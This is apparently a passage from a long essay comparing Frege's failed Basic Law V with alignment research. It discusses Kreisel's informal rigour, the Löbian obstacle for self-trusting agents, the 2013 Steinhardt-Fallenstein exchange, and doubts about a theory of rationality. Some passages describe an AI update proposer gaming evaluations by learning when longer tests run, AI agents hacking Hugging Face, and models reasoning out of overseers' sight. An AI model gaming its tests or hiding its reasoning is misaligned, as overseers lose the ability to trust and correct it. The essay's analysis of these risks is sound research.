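These systems can make changes that nobody could prove to be improvements, but they depend on how well the tests represent what the designers want. External tests seem hard to do without. Zhang and colleagues cite studies from 2023 and 2024 in which language models that revised their own answers stopped improving after a few rounds, or got worse without outside feedback. That evidence is old for this field, and newer models may do better.

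A gate with a longer time limit would reveal the loss in the chain above, since it would count the slow successes. Moser and colleagues therefore recommend testing with a short time limit in each round and occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer one. They leave open how fast the true score could fall if the program that proposes updates learns when the longer tests take place.

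## Was the formalization premature, and does the lesson carry over to alignment?

Nineteenth-century logicians generally shared the assumption that ruined Frege's system, which was that every concept has an extension. Dedekind relied on it without stating it, Russell believed in a class of everything, and Frege himself had used extensions in the ordinary prose of his 1884 book. The mistake existed before anyone turned it into an axiom, so the charge of premature formalization has to concern what the axiom added.

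Stating Basic Law V as an axiom helped in some ways. Frege's proofs have no gaps, so readers can see every use of the law, and Heck could establish that Frege's arithmetic makes no essential use of it once Hume's Principle is in place. In an informal proof, the same assumption might have gone unnoticed. The exact wording also made the refutation conclusive. Dedekind read Cantor's letter about inconsistent multiplicities many times without understanding it, while Frege could restate Russell's paradox in his own notation and identify the law at fault. But Russell had found the paradox a year earlier without needing Frege's axioms, by applying Cantor's proof to a class that he believed in on informal grounds.

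### An unclear concept

The claim that Frege stated his axioms before the concept was clear requires an account of what should come first. Georg Kreisel gave one in his 1967 paper "Informal rigour and completeness proofs". Dean and Kurokawa (2021) explain in *On the methodology of informal rigour* that formal rigour, for Kreisel, means stating rules and checking that a derivation follows them, which cannot help anyone choose the rules. Choosing them takes informal rigour, which means analysing the notions people already have until their evident properties settle as many questions as possible. Kreisel wrote that a precise formulation of what matters in a subject is "the result, not a starting point" of research. By this standard Frege's analysis was incomplete, because he analysed the notion of number with great care in 1884 but took extensions for granted.

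Kreisel thought that the everyday notion of a set is a "crude mixture" of finite sets of individuals, sets of things of some given kind, and properties with no limit on what they apply to. Properties of the last kind are common in ordinary thought but not in mathematics. For example, "is prime" is a property of numbers, while "is not a member of itself" isn't restricted to any kind of thing. Cantor had kept such cases apart, though vaguely, by allowing comprehension only within a given conceptual sphere and by separating sets from inconsistent multiplicities. Frege's sign for extensions attaches to the name of any concept. Nobody could ask in his language whether a concept has an extension, because his logic already implied that it does. His notation had removed Cantor's distinction, which is good evidence that he fixed the notation too early.

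It is hard to draw a general rule from this evidence, because Zermelo's 1908 axioms also came before a clear concept of set and have survived. Kreisel himself called Zermelo's later account "marvellously clear and comprehensive", but Zermelo reached it after years of work with the axioms.

Kreisel also missed a distinction until someone derived a contradiction. In the 1967 paper he wrote axioms for an idea of the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, who regarded mathematics as a series of mental constructions. The idea was an idealized mathematician who works in stages and proves more over time. Brouwer's mathematics also includes infinite sequences whose terms someone chooses one at a time. Such a sequence is never complete, so a rule that turns it into a second sequence should need only finitely many of its terms to determine each term of the second. Kreisel had adopted a version of this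 principle, called the continuity principle, in 1965.

John Myhill showed that the principle contradicts Kreisel's new axioms. Suppose the terms of the second sequence are 0 until the idealized mathematician knows that the first defines a rational number, and 1 from then on. These terms depend on when the mathematician learns this, which no finite number of terms of the first sequence can determine. Kreisel conceded that there may have been "a definite error", because he had not separated rules that use only the terms of a sequence from rules that use other information about it. Myhill concluded that "our formalizations correct our intuitions while our intuitions shape our formalizations". If he is right, we can't always finish the analysis before writing the axioms.

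Kreisel's best-known argument shows how one can check an exact definition against an informal notion. Informally, a sentence of first-order logic is valid if it is true in every possible domain, whatever its non-logical words mean. The usual definition considers only domains that are sets. It might therefore accept a sentence that fails in a larger domain, such as that of all sets. Kreisel ruled this out in three steps:

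1. If a sentence has a proof in the standard system, it is valid in the informal sense, because the axioms are true in every domain and the rules preserve truth.
2. If a sentence is valid in the informal sense, it is true in every domain that is a set.
3. If a sentence is true in every domain that is a set, it has a proof, by the completeness theorem that Gödel proved in 1929.

These steps form a circle, so the proof system, the informal notion and the exact definition all pick out the same sentences. Frege had no such argument for extensions. To make one, he would have needed an independent description of which concepts have extensions.

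The philosopher Rudolf Carnap thought exact definitions could depart further from informal notions. He called replacing an inexact concept with an exact one "explication", and judged the new concept mainly by its usefulness. In one of his examples, zoologists replaced an everyday concept of fish, which included whales, with a narrower one that supports more general laws. On this view, people can formalize a concept before it is clear, provided they are willing to replace the definition later. An inconsistent definition is still a failure, because a concept that lets us prove everything is useless.

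Imre Lakatos, who organized the conference at which Kreisel presented his paper, thought that mathematicians often find the right definition only by trying to prove something. His *Proofs and Refutations* follows a theorem that says the number of corners of a solid with flat faces, minus the number of edges, plus the number of faces, is 2. For a cube, 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside it gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. Lakatos preferred to find the step of the proof that fails for the hollow cube and make it a condition of the theorem, rather than declare that the hollow cube is not a proper solid. MacIver (2018) takes the book as a compelling argument that a purely formal view of proof is very limiting.

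Frege's failed repair of 1903 resembles the response Lakatos disliked, because it merely exempted the troublesome extensions from the comparison. Zermelo's separation is closer to the response Lakatos preferred. Russell's argument assumes that there is a collection of everything to select from, and separation explicitly requires a collection to select from. So the concept of an extension was unclear in 1893, but waiting might not have made it clearer.

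### Untested trust

The complaint that Frege trusted his axioms too soon is much stronger. He expected a dispute only over whether Basic Law V belongs to logic, and he thought section 31 showed that all his expressions refer. Writing proofs without gaps had removed one source of error, which may have made the whole system look safer than it was. But a gapless proof is no more reliable than its axioms, and two years earlier Cantor had published the argument that conflicts with Basic Law V. Church, by contrast, published his 1932 logic with a warning that he could only conjecture its consistency. His axioms also failed, so in that sense he too formalized too early, but he did not ask anyone to rely on them.

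Mathematicians debated a related question in the 1990s. Jaffe and Quinn's *Theoretical mathematics* (1993) warned against too little rigour. They compared proof to experiment in the natural sciences because both correct speculation and often turn up unexpected results. Without proofs, they argued, readers cannot tell which results are reliable, and few people will fill in a proof when someone else has already claimed the credit. One of their examples is the Italian school of algebraic geometry, which "collapsed after a generation of brilliant speculation". They proposed that authors clearly label unproved work, using words such as "conjecture" instead of "theorem".

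Labels would not have prevented Frege's mistake. In the published responses to the article, the historian Jeremy Gray pointed out that the hard case is an honest mistake, when the author and the referee both believe that a result has been established. Frege even marked the weak point of his system in the foreword, but he worried about the wrong problem with it.

William Thurston, in *On proof and progress in mathematics*, denied that mathematics owes its reliability to formal checking. In his experience, people are poor at checking the formal correctness of a proof but good at noticing weaknesses in its ideas. He considered the foundations of mathematics "much shakier than the mathematics that we do". This would explain why ordinary mathematicians lost so little in 1902, since their belief in arithmetic had never depended on anyone's axioms. However, mathematicians using the informal judgment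 that Thurston praises had noticed nothing wrong with extensions until a derivation revealed the problem.

Thurston adds a reason why formal definitions can hide what people know. People can think of the derivative in calculus as the slope of a tangent, the speed of a moving object, the best straight-line approximation to a curve, or a rule for manipulating symbols. These ways of thinking differ, but the differences start to disappear when people translate each one into a precise definition. Frege's single sign for extensions similarly obscured the differences between the notions in Kreisel's mixture. Thurston also thinks it is hard to choose definitions that suit all their present uses and will still suit later ones.

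Atiyah, in *Responses to "Theoretical Mathematics"*, objected that Jaffe and Quinn would have discouraged some of the best mathematics of the past, such as Euler's work with series that have no ordinary sum. He wanted mathematicians to work in a more "buccaneering style" when an area is new. He also cited W. V. D. Hodge, whose proof of a central theorem was faulty but whose ideas survived when better analysts repaired it. Frege's arithmetic survived in a similar way. Atiyah and Frege's critics can agree that new ideas need room for error, as long as nobody mistakes an early version for an established result.

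### What depended on the axiom

Frege certainly built too much on Basic Law V, and Russell's project depended on the same principle. But the damage hardly spread beyond the people trying to derive arithmetic from logic, and later logicians recovered most of Frege's mathematics. So only a few logicians built on the axiom too soon. If engineers or bankers had needed Basic Law V for their calculations, the nine years between its publication and refutation would have been far more dangerous.

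### What alignment has in common with set theory

The clearest similarity is that natural definitions fail when they apply to themselves. "Every condition determines a set" causes no trouble for primes or teacups. Likewise, "act only on a proof that the vault stays locked" is a sensible rule until an agent uses it to judge a successor that follows the same rule. In both subjects, repairs have meant giving up something that had seemed harmless:

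| Natural requirement | Repair | What the repair gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Every condition determines a set | Zermelo's separation | A set of everything |
| A language can define truth for all its own sentences | Tarski's separate language for truth | A single definition of truth for every language |
| An agent can approve successors that use its own proof system | A weaker theory for each successor | An unlimited line of successors |
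| The same | Fallenstein's variable levels of trust | Goals without a time limit |
| An agent knows its own probabilities exactly | Knowledge to within any small margin | Exact knowledge |

Mathematicians now largely agree on which losses they can accept in set theory. Few miss the set of everything, and those who want one can use Quine's New Foundations. Researchers who study agents have not reached similar agreement. A designer may be able to replace "someone eventually presses the button" with a deadline, but it is less clear how to make such a replacement for every goal we might want a powerful system to have.

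Researchers in both fields also found these problems by trying to be exact. Bensinger recalls that MIRI ran into self-reference as soon as it tried to sketch an aligned system, which fits Myhill's remark well. Before 2013, "the AI will only make changes that it has proved safe" might have sounded like a complete answer. The Löbian obstacle showed that this answer leaves out how the AI can trust what its successor proves.

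### Where the comparison fails

Russell showed that Frege's axioms were contradictory, so no collection of objects could satisfy them. The Löbian obstacle involves no such contradiction. Löb's theorem limits only what a consistent system can prove about itself, and it leaves arithmetic as credible as before. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also found the obstacle before anyone had built an agent it would affect. If they have a counterpart in the history of set theory, it is Gödel or Tarski rather than Frege. A limit theorem can still mislead people, who may take a limit on agents that act only on formal proofs to be a limit on every reliable way of reasoning.

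Contradictions are also unusually easy mistakes to detect. A definition of safety can be consistent and still describe the wrong thing, as the unsound system U does for arithmetic. Levine gives the hypothetical example of an AI tool for proving inequalities, whose designers specify that it must either produce a proof that a computer can check or answer "unknown". A mathematician asks it for a lemma, and it returns a proof of a weaker statement than she intended. She might, for instance, need an inequality for all real numbers and receive a proof that covers only the positive ones. The proof is correct and passes the check, so the fault lies in the definition of what the tool should do.

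The mathematician will probably notice the problem when she tries to use the lemma for a negative number. People who rely on a weak definition of safety may get no such warning before an accident. Levine also considers a content recommendation system whose designers want it to benefit users, but who leave "benefit" undefined and measure the time people spend on the platform. Content that makes someone angry or anxious can then score well. The design contains no formal contradiction, so nobody can refute it in a letter, as Russell refuted Frege's system.

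Jaffe and Quinn acknowledged in *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"* that a way of working that harms mathematics may suit physics. Physicists can use loose arguments partly because experiments correct them. Proofs and experiments are less helpful for checking a definition of safety. A proof can show that a system meets the definition, but not that the definition is right, and an experiment on today's systems may reveal little about more capable ones.

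The two subjects also differ in how much reason there is to trust practice that lacks a settled theory. Mathematicians kept calculating after 1902, and companies likewise deploy AI systems without a settled theory of alignment. But centuries of successful use gave people good reason to expect arithmetic to keep working. New AI systems have no comparable record, especially in situations that none of their predecessors have met. The success of mathematics without secure foundations is therefore poor evidence that AI will do well without them.

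Set theorists also had decades to work. Fifteen years passed between Frege's first volume and Zermelo's first axioms, and another twenty-two before Zermelo described his universes in stages. AI companies already use their systems to develop new ones, and OpenAI has announced a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher. Even if it misses that date by ten years, alignment researchers will have had less time than set theorists did. This is a reason to begin formalizing early, but also to doubt that the theory will be ready when people need it.

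### The case for foundational work

According to MIRI's 2018 account, the purpose of such theory is to let future developers see the problem clearly. Soares does not claim that it will tell engineers how to build a safe system. He writes that he would have to be careful to avoid nonsense if asked what "optimization" or "aiming" an AI means, and that "precisely naming a problem is half the battle". He thinks people could build very capable AI without clearing up these concepts, since evolution produced human intelligence without understanding it.

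Soares worries that training could produce a system with aims other than the ones its designers selected for. Evolution did something similar with humans. It selected our ancestors for passing on their genes, but people want things that were only correlated with this, and use birth control to get some of them without having children. This argument supports Kreisel's demand for careful analysis more directly than it supports work on Löb's theorem, because someone could accept it and still think proofs about successors are the wrong place to start.

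### The exchange of 2013

Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student, raised that objection in an online exchange in 2013. He pointed out that an AI system can choose which changes to make, so it can choose ones that are easy to verify. To check that a vault stays locked, for example, we could divide the possible states of the world into finitely many groups and record which groups might lead to which others. If no path in this record leads to an unlocked vault, the change is safe. The record may include paths that could never happen, so the check may reject some safe changes, but it will always finish. Steinhardt said that such methods had been extremely successful with fairly complex programs.

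Fallenstein replied that the Löbian obstacle has nothing to do with safe changes that nobody can verify. A designer who tells an AI to accept only proven changes already assumes that whatever it proves safe is safe. The AI needs the same inference when it builds a successor that will build others. Fallenstein imagined a series of a million systems, each designed by the one before. Neither the human designers nor the first system could examine the last one in detail, because it would rely on ideas they did not understand. They could trust it only because of how it came about. Steinhardt's check works on a design we can already describe, so it does not answer this point.

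Steinhardt's deeper objection was that MIRI's argument was very abstract and had no realistic example. People reason about their future selves and about one another without running into Löb's theorem, and his experience with AI and program verification suggested that the obstacle would not matter. Fallenstein granted that people avoid the obstacle, but doubted that ordinary human reasoning is reliable enough. If a copy of Steinhardt's mind ran on a computer and began to improve itself through billions of small changes, Fallenstein expected that it would either end up with different values or stop early because it could not be confident enough of each change. Formal proof was the only method Fallenstein knew that might provide enough confidence.

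Fallenstein also conceded that there were only toy examples of the obstacle, explaining that nobody could yet write down a general AI of any kind. The two agreed on roughly where they differed. Steinhardt expected that some form of reasoning closer to human reasoning would avoid the obstacle and still be safe enough for an AI that rewrites itself. Fallenstein thought this was possible but unlikely, and did not see how researchers would find such a form of reasoning.

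Another participant described an AI that bakes cakes with a robotic arm, in a box that also contains a button that kills a puppy. A safety module forbids any action with a non-negligible chance of pressing the button. Suppose the AI can also edit its own code, subject to the same module. The module need not forbid it to replace one sorting method with a faster one, because the module could prove that both methods always give the same result. The obstacle appears only if the AI tries to replace the safety module itself with one that will make its own judgments. The example supports Steinhardt by showing that a system could make many useful changes without meeting the obstacle, but it does not address Fallenstein's series of ever more capable designers.

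### Whether intelligence has an exact theory

Other critics doubt that there is anything exact to find. *Something like realism about rationality* traces the phrase "realism about rationality" to Richard Ngo in September 2018. Ngo used it for the view that intelligence is more like momentum than like evolutionary fitness, and he was sceptical of that view. Momentum has a precise equation. Biologists cannot do without the concept of fitness, but nobody can write a simple formula for it, because it depends on the whole organism and its environment.

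Ngo later explained that he mainly distrusted arguments from ideal cases. One animal can be fitter than another, but "perfect fitness" may be meaningless, and so may "perfect rationality". If so, theorems about ideal agents could all be correct and we could still learn little from them about the systems we build. This complaint is more radical than the ones against Frege, because more time would not help. Ngo suggested first studying how intelligence works in actual cases.

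Demski answered that he also thought rationality was more like fitness, but that this was no reason to give up. Biologists still benefit from a theory of evolution even though fitness has no simple formula. He also disagreed that his field mainly studies perfect reasoners. Logical induction was an attempt to describe reasoners with limited computing power, although it still needs an enormous amount. He thought researchers had inherited an ideal from decision theory and were trying to make it more realistic. Ngo replied that this would not achieve much if the ideal itself makes no sense.

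Dean and Kurokawa quote Kreisel's remark that people who first examine a traditional notion usually find unexpected ambiguities, and that the shock leads them to suppose there is nothing behind it. Kreisel thought that in many cases, including sets, logical validity and mechanical procedures, a few basic distinctions were enough to get decisive results. These precedents are encouraging, but they all come from mathematics and logic, so they don't show that the same will happen with intelligence.

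Another critic in the discussion with Ngo and Demski listed three conditions that MIRI's programme would have to meet to reduce risk: researchers would have to learn more about ideal agents than they already know, this knowledge would have to help people build AI that they understand better, and it would have to arrive in time. Set theory met conditions like the first two but never faced a deadline. Ngo has since changed his mind and now holds a view very close to the one he criticized.

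### Trained neural networks

Most of this theory describes agents whose designers know how they reason. A trained neural network, the kind of program behind current AI systems, has no list of axioms and no rule that it must prove an action safe before taking it, so Löb's theorem does not apply to it directly. Levine writes that even the engineers who design such a system often cannot understand how it thinks, except by reading the text it produces while reasoning. Investigators relied on such text after AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Levine adds that newer models can increasingly reason without writing anything down.

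MIRI had anticipated some of this in 2018. It thought that a general AI built on the principles of the time would be too opaque to align, even if researchers made it much more robust. It proposed looking for new foundations for optimization as an alternative to the gradual adjustment that trains neural networks. It kept the technical details private, so outsiders could not easily judge whether the alternative was realistic.

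Demski has since lost interest in the Löbian approach to tiling. He thinks results about probability can be strong enough while relying on less suspicious solutions, and that maximizing expected value describes an agent better. He would rather prove that a whole system has certain safety properties than have it prove each action safe. He still expects reasoning like Löb's to matter for cooperation between agents. The programme that critics attacked in 2013 has therefore changed in roughly the direction Steinhardt wanted, though Demski still thinks that trust in one's successors is a real problem.

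Researchers also disagree about how much self-improvement a theory of trained systems has to cover. One researcher suggested to Demski that it might be easier to study systems that learn unknown algorithms but keep a fixed method of learning, which he or she took to include today's deep learning. Such a system would not rewrite itself completely, so a theory could set aside some of the problems of self-trust. Demski replied that if we don't know what algorithm a system has learned, we cannot rule out that it contains agents with their own views about self-improvement. The first researcher hoped for arguments showing how to keep any such agents limited and contained, but agreed that getting a system's inner aims right is very hard, and doubted that people were competent enough to work out how within two decades.
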